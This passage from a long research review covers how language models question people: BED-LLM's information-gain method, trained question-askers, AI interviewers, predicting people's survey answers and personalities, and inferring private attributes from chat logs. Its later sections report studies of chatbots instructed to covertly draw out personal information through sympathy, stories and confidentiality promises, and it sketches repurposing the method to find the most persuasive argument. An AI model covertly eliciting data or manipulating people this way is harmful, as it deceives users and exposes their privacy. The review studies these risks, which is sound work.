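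Overall, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model for its next question. (The 18 pairs of results in the paper's main table average slightly more, about 40 points.) It more than doubled the success rate in over half of the set-ups and never lowered it. GPT-4o's results show how much of this came from the full formula, as opposed to just looking for even splits:

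| Hidden target | Prompting alone | Most even split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

Even splits account for most of the improvement on animals but only a fifth of it on things. The calculation itself also mattered. GPT-4o identified 70% of the animals when it used its own judgement to choose from the same kind of candidate questions, compared with 93% when it used the calculation. BED-LLM is slower, however. With Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, a full set of 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes with prompting alone.

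Film preferences were a harder test, because a person's taste has no single correct answer to guess. Here θ was a paragraph describing a person's likes and dislikes. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model write one for each of 200 real users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, based on that user's ratings. A second model then played the user and answered five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as its last option. After each answer the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user scored them from 1 to 5.

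BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from prompting alone and those from a version that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were. Prompting alone did better against BED-LLM than it had in 20 Questions. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is encouraging because a real user would also differ from the questioner.

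### The formula works for any target

The developer chooses what θ represents in the formula. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that θ could be a user's preferences, the answer to a question, or a piece of content she wants, but a developer could just as easily make it the argument most likely to change her mind.

Take the four types of homeowner again, and suppose that figures on heat output would win over those who dread the cold, while figures on savings would win over those who dread the bill. An adviser wants to know which heat pump suits her house. A manufacturer's sales agent wants to know which argument to use. The formula scores the same questions differently for each of them:

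| Question | Gain about the right heat pump | Gain about the winning argument |
|---|---|---|
| Does your house have more than three bedrooms? | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Which worries you more, a cold house or a big bill? | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Would you pay extra for the most powerful model? | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Do you take milk in your tea? | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The sales agent could run the BED-LLM loop with only the hypotheses changed. It would list arguments instead of heat pumps, discard those that didn't fit her answers, and ask about her worries first.

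In this example, questioning would be pointless if the same argument worked best on all four types. The sales agent would have no uncertainty about which argument to use, so every question would give it 0 bits. Hackenburg and colleagues' view of political persuasion is close to this case. The BED-LLM experiments can't settle whether that view is right, because their targets were hidden objects and tastes in films.

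### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM has to repeat its calculations before every question. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, did the calculations during training instead, so that the finished model could ask a good question straight away. Amortising here means doing a calculation once, in advance, so that every later use can draw on it.

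Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on 20 Questions. From a given point in a game, the model produced eight alternative continuations, which were each scored, and training adjusted the model towards those that beat the group's average. One part of the score was the expected information gain of the next question. The other part, counted over three turns, gave 5 points for naming the hidden object and subtracted 1 point for any other question. This second part rewards a model for looking slightly ahead, whereas BED-LLM chooses each question only for its immediate information gain.

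Early on, the models rarely made a specific guess, so the researchers rewarded only correct guesses for the first half of training, then added a reward for information gain.

The smaller model more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants, two categories absent from the training games. The larger one improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants, perhaps because it was already better at the game. Both ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. The researchers didn't test the two parts of the score separately, so the improvement may come more from the reward for correct guesses than from information gain.

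The models also took MediQ, a test in which a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question about the case. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the rate at which it committed to wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy was nearly unchanged, going from 54.1% to 54.2%, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. Practice at a guessing game thus helped little with medical questions, at least for models of this size.

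Hartmann and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on how reliably BED-LLM works. When they ran it on the larger model, it identified fewer animals than the untrained model did, although Choudhury and colleagues never saw it lower the success rate. Hartmann and colleagues used another programmer's reconstruction of the method and a different model to answer the questions, so the fault may lie in the reconstruction.

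Auzina and colleagues published a related method, ΔBelief-RL, in February 2026. It rewards a model whenever an answer makes the model more confident in the correct target. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the method's benefits carried over to customer service and personalisation. They object that a model may become more confident without gaining any real information, but they didn't compare the two methods directly.

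### Interviewers that follow a guide

Information gain is hard to calculate when the questioner can't list the possible answers. A researcher studying how people think about migration, for example, hopes to hear considerations she hasn't thought of. AI interviewers therefore usually conduct semi-structured interviews, following a researcher's guide and improvising follow-up questions.

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, used such a system to interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy. The interviewer began by reminding people that there were no right or wrong answers, then asked a broad question about migration before narrower ones. Its instructions were to stay neutral, listen actively and ask follow-ups that let people elaborate without steering them. Some participants spoke to it, some typed, and some could choose. Afterwards they all completed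 a standard survey with every migration question from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a major academic survey of voters.

The interviews brought out reasoning that the survey missed. Groups with similar attitudes on the survey's scales sometimes had very different ideas of what migration involves. Wuttke and colleagues give the example of imaginary respondents with identical anti-immigration answers, one because she has struggled to find a flat and another because she absorbed the view from her family. People who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as the survey, but completion rates differed between conditions, and those who gave up may have liked it less.

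The quality of the interviews depended heavily on the underlying model. In a pre-test, the researchers tried GPT-5, which OpenAI had released shortly before the study began. With the same prompts, it drifted off topic and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o for the typed interviews. They also had to adjust an early version of the voice interviewer because it interrupted people who were still thinking.

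*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing five AI interviewers that other researchers had designed. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics, for a total of 450 participants: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work. Interviews lasted up to 30 minutes. All five interviewers ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, and followed the same guides, so differences between them came mainly from their design.

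The most successful interviewer, LLMRoleplay, covered more of the interview guide than the others and drew out the most relevant material. It asked a specific question about every item, asked for an example when an answer was vague, and made clear when it was moving on. When one participant said that older and younger Asian Americans tended to disagree about politics, it asked which politicians or policies they disagreed on. The most common failure was repeating questions. Another interviewer, InterviewGPT, was especially prone to this when an answer fell short, and one participant complained of hearing a question for the sixth time.

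AI interviewing can also reach far more people than these studies did. Ivey and colleagues point to *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, a study that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in March 2026. It is uncertain how much quality suffers. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI interviewers performed about as well as student interviewers but collected less detailed material than experts.

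### Answers that people make up on the spot

All of these methods treat an answer as evidence of a view the person already holds, but people sometimes answer without having one. The email experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to showing this, because some people stated a rule and then broke it when they judged real addresses. They may have had a settled view and described it badly, or they may have had no view until they saw the examples. Li and colleagues checked whether the questioning had shifted people's judgements and found no sign that it had.

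An invented answer is especially damaging in BED-LLM, which discards hypotheses that contradict what the person has said. If the homeowner has never considered noise and says it doesn't matter to her, the system may discard every quiet heat pump on its list and base its later questions on that mistake. The 20% cut-off gives some protection, because a hypothesis survives if the answer is merely surprising. The second term of the formula would also lower the score of a question about noise if the model estimated that people like her answer it unreliably. But the model has to make that estimate itself, and it may be as overconfident about how people answer as it is about who the hidden celebrity is.

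BED-LLM uses multiple-choice questions because a model's uncertainty is easy to measure over a handful of options but hard to measure over free-form replies. Wuttke and colleagues warn that ready-made options can give people ideas they didn't have before. Open questions avoid this, but their answers are harder for the system to score.

### Simulated users

Researchers often test questioners on simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive. Neither BED-LLM's film test nor the medical test by Hartmann and colleagues involved human participants. Simulated users are unusually easy to question. Each of the 200 simulated film fans answered from a written description of their tastes, so they always had a preference to report and did not have to invent one. The same model also judged the recommendations.

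Li and colleagues tested how well simulated people can stand in for real ones by repeating their experiment with GPT-4 playing the participants. The methods that worked well on simulated people also tended to work well on real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread. The researchers had given GPT-4 one-line moral outlooks, such as following Kant's ethics, which may be too simple to capture real people's moral judgements.

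Ivey and colleagues built more elaborate simulated interviewees. Each had a short biography, a bank of 200 memories, and settings for traits such as talkativeness, self-reflection and willingness to share sensitive information. To answer a question, the simulated interviewee retrieved the five memories that seemed most relevant, with some random error to imitate forgetting. Experts in qualitative research found excerpts from these simulated interviews about as realistic as excerpts from interviews with people.

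The researchers then ran the same five interviewers on both groups and compared the scores. The average correlation across 12 measures was 0.86, so the simulation predicted well which interviewers would cover their topics, ask leading questions or draw out long replies. It predicted how people felt less well, with correlations of 0.67 for overall experience and 0.60 for comfort.

One reason is that simulated participants told the interviewer when a question made them uncomfortable, and it usually moved on. Real people more often said nothing to the interviewer and reported the question through a separate button or in a survey afterwards. The interviewer then had no sign that anything was wrong and was more likely to keep probing.

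## How well a model predicts a person from the answers

Simulated users always have an answer, so only tests on real people can show how well a model gets to know someone. To pass such a test, the model has to predict a person's views better than it could have before the conversation. If it predicted the homeowner's opinions no better after a long conversation than from her age and politics alone, an assistant or a salesman would gain little by talking to her.

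### A two-hour interview with a machine

Park and colleagues took their interview questions from the American Voices Project, a study in which researchers talk to people across the United States about their lives. They wanted a script that covered many topics and was written without their later tests in mind. The script starts with the person's life story, with about ten minutes for the answer, and then covers family, neighbourhood, work, health, politics, race, religion and money.

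The AI interviewer worked through 99 scripted questions in order, each with a time limit. After each answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to follow up or move on. It could move on after someone gave their job as dentist, but might ask about particular trails if someone said they had loved nature as a child in New Hampshire. The interviewer asked an average of about 82 follow-up questions per person.

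Models can lose track of details in a very long transcript, so the interviewer, GPT-4o, condensed what the participant had said into short notes, such as a place of birth or a liking for the outdoors. It used these notes and the last 5,000 characters of the conversation to choose its next question. It judged whether the participant had covered what the scripted question was meant to find out, whereas BED-LLM calculates expected information gain.

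Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and each spoke about 6,500 words. In a pilot where the AI conducted 25 interviews and people conducted ten, the two sets of transcripts were equally useful for predicting survey answers. A pilot that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

Participants then completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five experiments. The retest two weeks later covered all of these.

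### What the interview added

The main results come from Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The researchers gave it material about one participant at a time and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The simplest material was the participant's age, gender, race, political ideology and party. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, which left 150.

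| What the prediction relied on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic facts barely helped here, adding about one point to what the model could have scored by giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added ten points, half the gap between that baseline and how often people gave the same answer when asked again. With the survey answers as well, the model closed two-thirds of the gap.

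A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so people's agreement with themselves isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose the homeowner gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from a real shortfall in the model's information about people, and that shortfall may be larger than the table suggests.

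Part of the improvement came from answers that were already in the interviews. The average interview stated the answer to about 10% of a person's survey questions and implied the answer to another 31%. One participant mentioned having been on disability benefits for 17 years, which almost certainly means she has no supervisor at work. Another said she no longer trusted banks and preferred credit unions. The interviews stated or implied answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Even on questions that the transcript didn't clearly address, the model predicted answers better from the interview than from demographic facts, by about five points.

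The model predicted people almost as well after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour transcript. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of talk kept three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Those minutes came from all over a wide-ranging conversation, however, and 24 minutes on a single topic, such as heating systems, might predict much less. Accuracy was also only slightly lower (68.7%) when bullet-point summaries replaced the transcripts, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the content of the answers and hardly at all on their phrasing.

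The interview also made the model's answers less generic. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. When it had interview and survey answers, it matched the simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

Better models also predict more accurately. GPT-4o, which the researchers used in an earlier analysis of the same data, scored 65.6% with the interview, about four points below Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on a thousand other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored 75.2% with the interview and survey material but 62.2% with demographics alone, so training on other people's answers did not replace information about the individual.

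Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in these results. They collected the data before founding the company and have published their code. The results may not carry over to other populations, because the participants were American, answered in English and came from an opt-in panel with few people who had not finished high school.

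### Choices with money at stake

The interview did not help predict what people did in the games. In the dictator game, a player receives $5 and decides how much to give another participant, who has no say. In the public goods game, four players receive $4 each and choose how much to put into a pot, which the researchers double and divide equally among the players. The other games test trust, reciprocity and cooperation.

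Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between predicted and actual choices. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave a gap of 0.28. Claude Opus 5.5's gap was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and the differences between conditions were small enough to be due to chance. The trained model did somewhat better than Claude, with a gap of 0.24, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21.

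The transcripts contained little that the model could use. Nobody had said how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers used to look for a basis for inferring it, found one in about 5% of cases. The simulated players also favoured the choice that earned the most money more than real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but may not capture how people act on those values when money or reputation is involved.

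An assistant might correctly predict that the homeowner would call climate change a serious problem in a survey, yet be unable to predict whether she would pay £2,000 extra for the cleaner system. The games are a narrow test of this, since they involve small sums, strangers and unfamiliar rules. They also left limited room for improvement, because the average choice was already a fairly good guess. Still, they are the study's only direct test of predicting choices with real money at stake, and two hours of conversation did not make those predictions more accurate.

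Records of past behaviour may predict what a person will do better than interview answers can. Park and colleagues point to earlier research in which a model used logs of people's everyday computer use to predict what they would do next. If that holds for purchases, a shop that knows what the homeowner has bought could predict her next purchase better than an interviewer who knows her life story.

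Simulated people also overreacted in the five experiments, each of which compared two versions of a situation, such as a stranger described in humanising or dehumanising terms. The typical effect was about eight times as large in simulations based on demographic facts as in real participants, and still about five times as large in simulations based on interview and survey answers. The simulations did rank the five effects in roughly the right order, but an advertiser who tested a message on simulated customers could badly overestimate how much it would influence real ones.

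### Personality from fifteen messages

In February 2024, Peters and colleagues tested what a model could learn about personality from a short chat. Each of 566 Americans sent 15 messages to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was told to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, the second to get to know the user as if they had just met, and the third simply to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the person from 1 to 5 on each trait.

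The chatbot's instructions made a large difference. The table gives the average correlation with people's own questionnaire scores, and what it would mean for one person if scores and ratings followed a bell curve:

| Chatbot's task | Average r | Variation accounted for | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess personality | 0.443 | 20% | 65% |
| Get acquainted | 0.218 | 5% | 57% |
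| Assist | 0.117 | 1% | 54% |

The last column gives the chance that the model places someone in the correct half of the population on a trait such as extraversion. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even the chatbot meant to assess personality would misplace about one person in three. Its ratings also narrow down a person's exact score very little. At an r of 0.443, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than if the model rated everyone as average.

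A weak correlation can still be useful to someone dealing with many people. A company that sent an advertisement to the half of its users whom the model rated more extraverted would reach about 65 extraverts in every hundred, compared with 50 if it chose at random. The same rating would be wrong too often to be much use to an employer or therapist judging one person. These figures don't measure whether reaching more extraverts makes the advertisement more effective.

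Some traits were easier to infer than others. When users could use the assessing chatbot however they liked, the correlation was 0.64 for neuroticism but 0.245 for agreeableness. Each version of the experiment had only about 95 participants, so the true figure for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.42. Telling users to have a natural conversation instead made no significant difference.

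The homeowner who only asks about boilers most resembles the people who used the ordinary assistant, from whom the model learned almost nothing. Peters and colleagues note that people with a real need might reveal more than paid participants, and that longer or repeated conversations could help the model learn more. Newer models would probably also do somewhat better.

Other research has found weaker predictions. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of interviews with 102 people, each about 15 minutes long. The correlations between its personality ratings and people's own scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. The interviewers had asked everyone the same five questions, about the previous day and some recent good and bad experiences, and hadn't adapted them to bring out personality.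 This fits Peters and colleagues' finding that the choice of questions matters.

Zhu and colleagues also made the task harder in ways a real system wouldn't. They removed common words and punctuation from the transcripts, and measured personality with a questionnaire that has only two questions per trait, which makes the scores less reliable. Also, 94% of the participants were men. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about inferring personality from ordinary speech, but they don't overturn the stronger results from a chatbot that asks about personality.

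Their study also shows why a small average error can be misleading. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, was off by just 0.16 points on conscientiousness when the researchers averaged over everyone, but the correlation for that trait was −0.02. Its predictions were roughly right for the group as a whole and useless for telling who was more conscientious than whom.

### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues also predicted the Big Five traits. They report a correlation of 0.83 from the interview and 0.86 from the interview and survey answers combined. These figures can't be compared with the 0.443 from Peters and colleagues, because they measure something different.

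Peters and colleagues calculated the correlation r across people, separately for each trait. Their r for extraversion is high if the model rates more extraverted people higher. Park and colleagues instead calculated r across the five traits within each person, then averaged the results over everyone. Their r is high if the model rates a person's stronger traits above their weaker ones. A model can get a high r this way without distinguishing between people, because many people have similar profiles.

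Suppose a model gives the same five ratings to the homeowner and her brother:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of both | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Homeowner | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Brother | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

The method that Park and colleagues used gives a correlation of about 0.8 for each sibling. The model gets no credit under the other method because its ratings don't distinguish the siblings on any trait.

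Given only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's scores with a correlation of 0.73, but its ratings were off by an average of 0.65 points on the five-point scale. Giving everyone the sample's average would have produced the same error. The interview reduced the error to 0.57 points, and adding survey answers reduced it to 0.47. Participants' own scores two weeks later differed from their first scores by 0.30 points. These errors are a better measure than the correlation of what the model learned about individuals, and they suggest a real but moderate improvement.

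### What models infer without asking

An assistant may not need to ask anything, because people reveal a lot about themselves in passing. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used language models to infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles. Researchers have since turned to chat logs, which can span months and cover health, work and family.

The most detailed evidence comes from Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They collected full ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that their filter flagged as stating a personal trait of the user, such as age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

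They report the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Their figures for each group also make it possible to work out roughly how many users the model got right:

| Attribute | F1 | Model correct | Commonest answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 52% | 40% |

The model's strongest result, predicting country, may also be the least surprising, because a user who writes in Portuguese is probably from Brazil. The filter also targeted statements about the person, so place names and local currencies may have survived in other messages. For gender and age, the model did only 10 to 12 points better than always guessing the most common answer. Even that improvement undermines the assumption that deleting the obvious personal details makes a chat log anonymous.

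When the model settled on the correct gender or country, it did so within the first 5% of the person's messages in at least half the cases. Age typically took 70% of the history. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which such details accumulated over repeated conversations, and the figures for age suggest that some of them need a long record.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 out of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation, including clinical and economic details. This was the most extreme case in the study, so it is weak evidence of how much a model can infer from a typical conversation.

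Zaman and Garimella also tested something close to Chaudhary's claim that conversations are far more intimate than records of online activity. They had search and video histories for 212 of the Indian users and ran the same kind of inference on each source. ChatGPT logs were best for predicting age, education and voting preference, while Google and YouTube searches were better for gender, religion and income. On these attributes, chat logs were about as revealing as the records advertisers have used for two decades. The comparison doesn't cover fears, plans or half-formed intentions, which worry Chaudhary and Penn most.

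Systems that build profiles may store much weaker guesses than these. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model list as many lasting characteristics of a user as it can find in a conversation, including implied ones, with a confidence score for each. Characteristics that are hinted at repeatedly get a score of at least 0.6. From the homeowner's questions about price, the model would probably record with fairly high confidence that she is short of money, even if she was asking for her brother's sake. The score reflects how strongly her words hint at a trait, and it can be assigned without checking how often such hints are right.

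### Whose profile comes out wrong

Zaman and Garimella found that the model was wrong much more often about some groups than others. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It didn't identify the correct age bracket for any of the 59 users aged 45 or older.

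The model gave a short explanation for each guess, and the researchers read 600 of them. In these, it repeatedly associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and current interests with young people. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the model's errors here fit the same associations. If a homeowner repairs refrigerators for a living and asks detailed questions about compressors, the model could easily profile them as a man.

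Studies that questioned people directly found smaller differences. Peters and colleagues found few significant gaps by gender, age, race, education or income. In one exception, the ratings tracked agreeableness and conscientiousness better among people earning under $50,000 than among those earning more. The researchers had to pool the results from all their chatbots and split each characteristic into two broad groups, so they could have missed many differences.

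Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the groups that the model predicted best and worst. With demographic facts alone, the gap was 7.9 points across political ideologies and 6.9 points across levels of education. With interview and survey answers combined, the gaps shrank to 5.2 and 2.7 points. These were about the same as or smaller than the gaps in how consistently those groups answered the questions themselves. But the interview alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, and the interview and survey answers together widened the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often.

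These studies cover different countries, attributes and models, so they can't prove that questioning people reduces the errors. But this explanation is plausible, because a model that has little information about someone has to fill in the rest from what it associates with similar people. A direct question would correct many of these mistakes, but an overconfident model may never ask it. A model that puts a 99% probability on the wrong gender would calculate that asking about gender yields at most 0.08 bits of information on average, and would ask about something else.

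## Whether people notice that they are being drawn out

A person can see what a model asks her but not what it infers about her. If the homeowner asks about radiators and the assistant asks her age, she may wonder why, and then refuse to answer, answer vaguely or lie. She is less likely to do so if the question seems relevant to the conversation.

### A trial of four chatbots

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial with 502 people, mostly from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Each person talked to one of twelve chatbots, made by giving each of three open models four different sets of instructions. The models were a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 and a small model from Mistral. Participants could talk about anything. Until the researchers explained the real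 purpose at the end, participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot.

The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions that didn't mention personal information. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details throughout. The useful-first chatbot helped with the person's request before asking for personal details. The reciprocal chatbot also helped first, but it responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, avoided judging, and assured the person of confidentiality.

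A separate language model counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories from names to credit card numbers. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and said whether they had given it false information. Zhan and colleagues report the amounts and ratings in charts and statistical comparisons but give no averages, so the table shows only how the chatbots ranked. The last column covers 40 people whose false answers the researchers confirmed.

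| Chatbot | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | Confirmed false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Lower | Higher | 3 people |
| Direct | Most (level with useful-first) | Higher | Below benign and reciprocal | 16 people |
| Useful-first | Most (level with direct) | Higher | Below benign | 17 people |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than benign | Lower | Not significantly different from benign | 4 people |

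People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The claim that such chatbots obtain "up to 12.5 times" more personal information comes from a King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), and is not in the paper's text.

Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although it drew out significantly less information than the direct and useful-first strategies, partly because people answered more truthfully and perceived less risk. A company that wanted accurate profiles of returning customers might agree, but a fraudster collecting phone numbers might prefer a strategy that collects more.

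The trial provides little evidence on whether being helpful makes people more forthcoming, because the direct chatbot also dealt with the person's request before asking for details in 54% of its conversations, though nobody had instructed it to. The large Llama model got more details from people than either small model did, partly because one of the small ones, the Mistral model, often stopped asking after two or three exchanges. People complained that the large model asked too many questions at once, but they didn't rate it as riskier.

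The researchers measured how often people answered requests from only two of the twelve chatbots, both running on the large Llama model. People answered 84% of the useful-first chatbot's requests and 88% of the reciprocal chatbot's. For comparison, another 50 people saw an optional form that promised a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 12 entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information.

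People probably do disclose more in conversation than on a form. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes earlier work by Adam and colleagues, in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that asked for information piece by piece than to one that asked for it all at once. But Zhan and colleagues' comparison of the 84% and 88% with the 6% who completed the form exaggerates the gap, because the 6% excludes anyone who skipped even one field. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas the chatbot's users had to decline each question.

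### Why the reciprocal chatbot seemed low in risk

The reciprocal chatbot asked for personal information about as often as the direct and useful-first chatbots, so asking less doesn't explain why it seemed safer. Its questions followed more naturally from what people had said. When one person wanted honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met. The person replied that they had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the relationship.

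A user of the useful-first chatbot was thinking of leaving a badly paid job with awkward colleagues. The chatbot asked what had happened with the colleagues, then asked for the user's name and age. The user had expected questions about skills and eventually had to repeat the original request. The question that uncovered a mother's disapproval suited the conversation, even though such disapproval is more intimate than a name.

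People expressed discomfort with the questions in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the useful-first chatbot. One person said it felt like being "interrogated". Zhan and colleagues found no reports of discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although one of its users asked why "just an AI" needed the information.

People therefore seem to have judged the risk partly by whether a question seemed relevant. Relevance is a poor guide to what happens to the answer, because an operator can store or sell a relevant answer as easily as an irrelevant one.

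The assurances of confidentiality may also have lowered the perceived risk. The university did keep the data secure, but a dishonest operator could deceive users by making the same promise. Zhan and colleagues didn't test the promise, the sympathy and the stories separately, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that the stories had much effect. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), people tend to reveal more after a chatbot reveals something about itself, but the benefits depend on whether the disclosure seems relevant and appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed findings, including a case in which a chatbot's deep, reciprocal self-disclosure did not create intimacy. In the trial, a few people found the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic, but none complained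 about its supportive manner.

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied covert questioning with 84 participants in China, most of them students. The most adaptive chatbot scored no worse for trust and usability than a plainer one, and sometimes better. One participant thought the questions were there to help the chatbot do its job, and another found the chatbot hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. Peters and colleagues likewise found that covert personality assessment did not make the conversation worse for users.

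Zhang and colleagues conclude that people failed to detect the manipulation, but their evidence is indirect. The plainer chatbot also had a hidden aim, so the comparison can't show whether people would have trusted an honest one more. High ratings also don't prove that people noticed nothing, since someone can suspect why a chatbot is asking questions and still find it pleasant and useful.

### Refusals and false answers

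Many people in Zhan and colleagues' trial protected themselves when the questions seemed excessive. Some gave vague answers, such as an age range of 21 to 25 or only that they came from Europe. Others made up a name, and one said that "Josh" was "fictitious for safety reasons". The researchers saw people openly invent details like this only with the direct and useful-first chatbots.

To check whether people were honest about lying, the researchers sampled 70 participants who said they had given false data and 70 who said they hadn't. They compared the conversations with records held by Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. In 57 of the 61 cases they could check, people had described their own behaviour correctly. Many had lied to the chatbot about details they had already given Prolific.

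The 40 confirmed cases don't show how often people lied to each chatbot. The benign chatbot seldom asked for anything, so its users had few chances to lie. The records also covered only basic facts such as age, gender, country and employment. A person could have told the reciprocal chatbot her real age and then invented a story about her marriage, and the researchers could not have known.

A person who lies to an assistant may also get worse help. If the homeowner gives a false location, the assistant may recommend a heat pump for the wrong climate. The lie may also protect her less than she expects, because a model can still draw inferences from everything else she says.

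Some people resist more quietly, like the interviewees in Ivey and colleagues' study who didn't tell the interviewer that a question bothered them. A chatbot's operator could mistake that silence for consent. Firm rules seem to help people refuse openly. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants answered several questions about work but refused to give a password because company policy forbade it.

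### Telling a machine or telling a person

People might be less guarded with a machine because it can't disapprove of them or gossip about them. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a machine than with one run by a human. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues* describes work by Sundar and colleagues, who offer another explanation, that people believe machines handle information more securely. This belief could be badly mistaken, since a chatbot can keep a complete record of what someone tells it.

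Not every study finds that people are more open with a machine than with a human. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* compared medical conversations with a chatbot, with a human through a computer, and with a human face to face. People were about equally open in all three before any adjustment for age and gender. However, many of those who talked to a human through a computer believed they were talking to a machine, which makes it harder to isolate the machine's effect.

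The medium alone may affect how much people disclose less than they think. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found no systematic difference in disclosure across these forms of online interview. But one person told an interviewer that difficult subjects were much easier to discuss with a stranger over chat than in person.

Findings about a chatbot's appearance and personality conflict. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), people disclosed more to a chatbot that looked more human. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes a counselling experiment in which people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual interface cue. In work by Zhou and colleagues, job applicants were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot interviewer than in a cheerful one. Applicants may want an interviewer who takes their answers seriously, while someone discussing a family problem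 may want sympathy.

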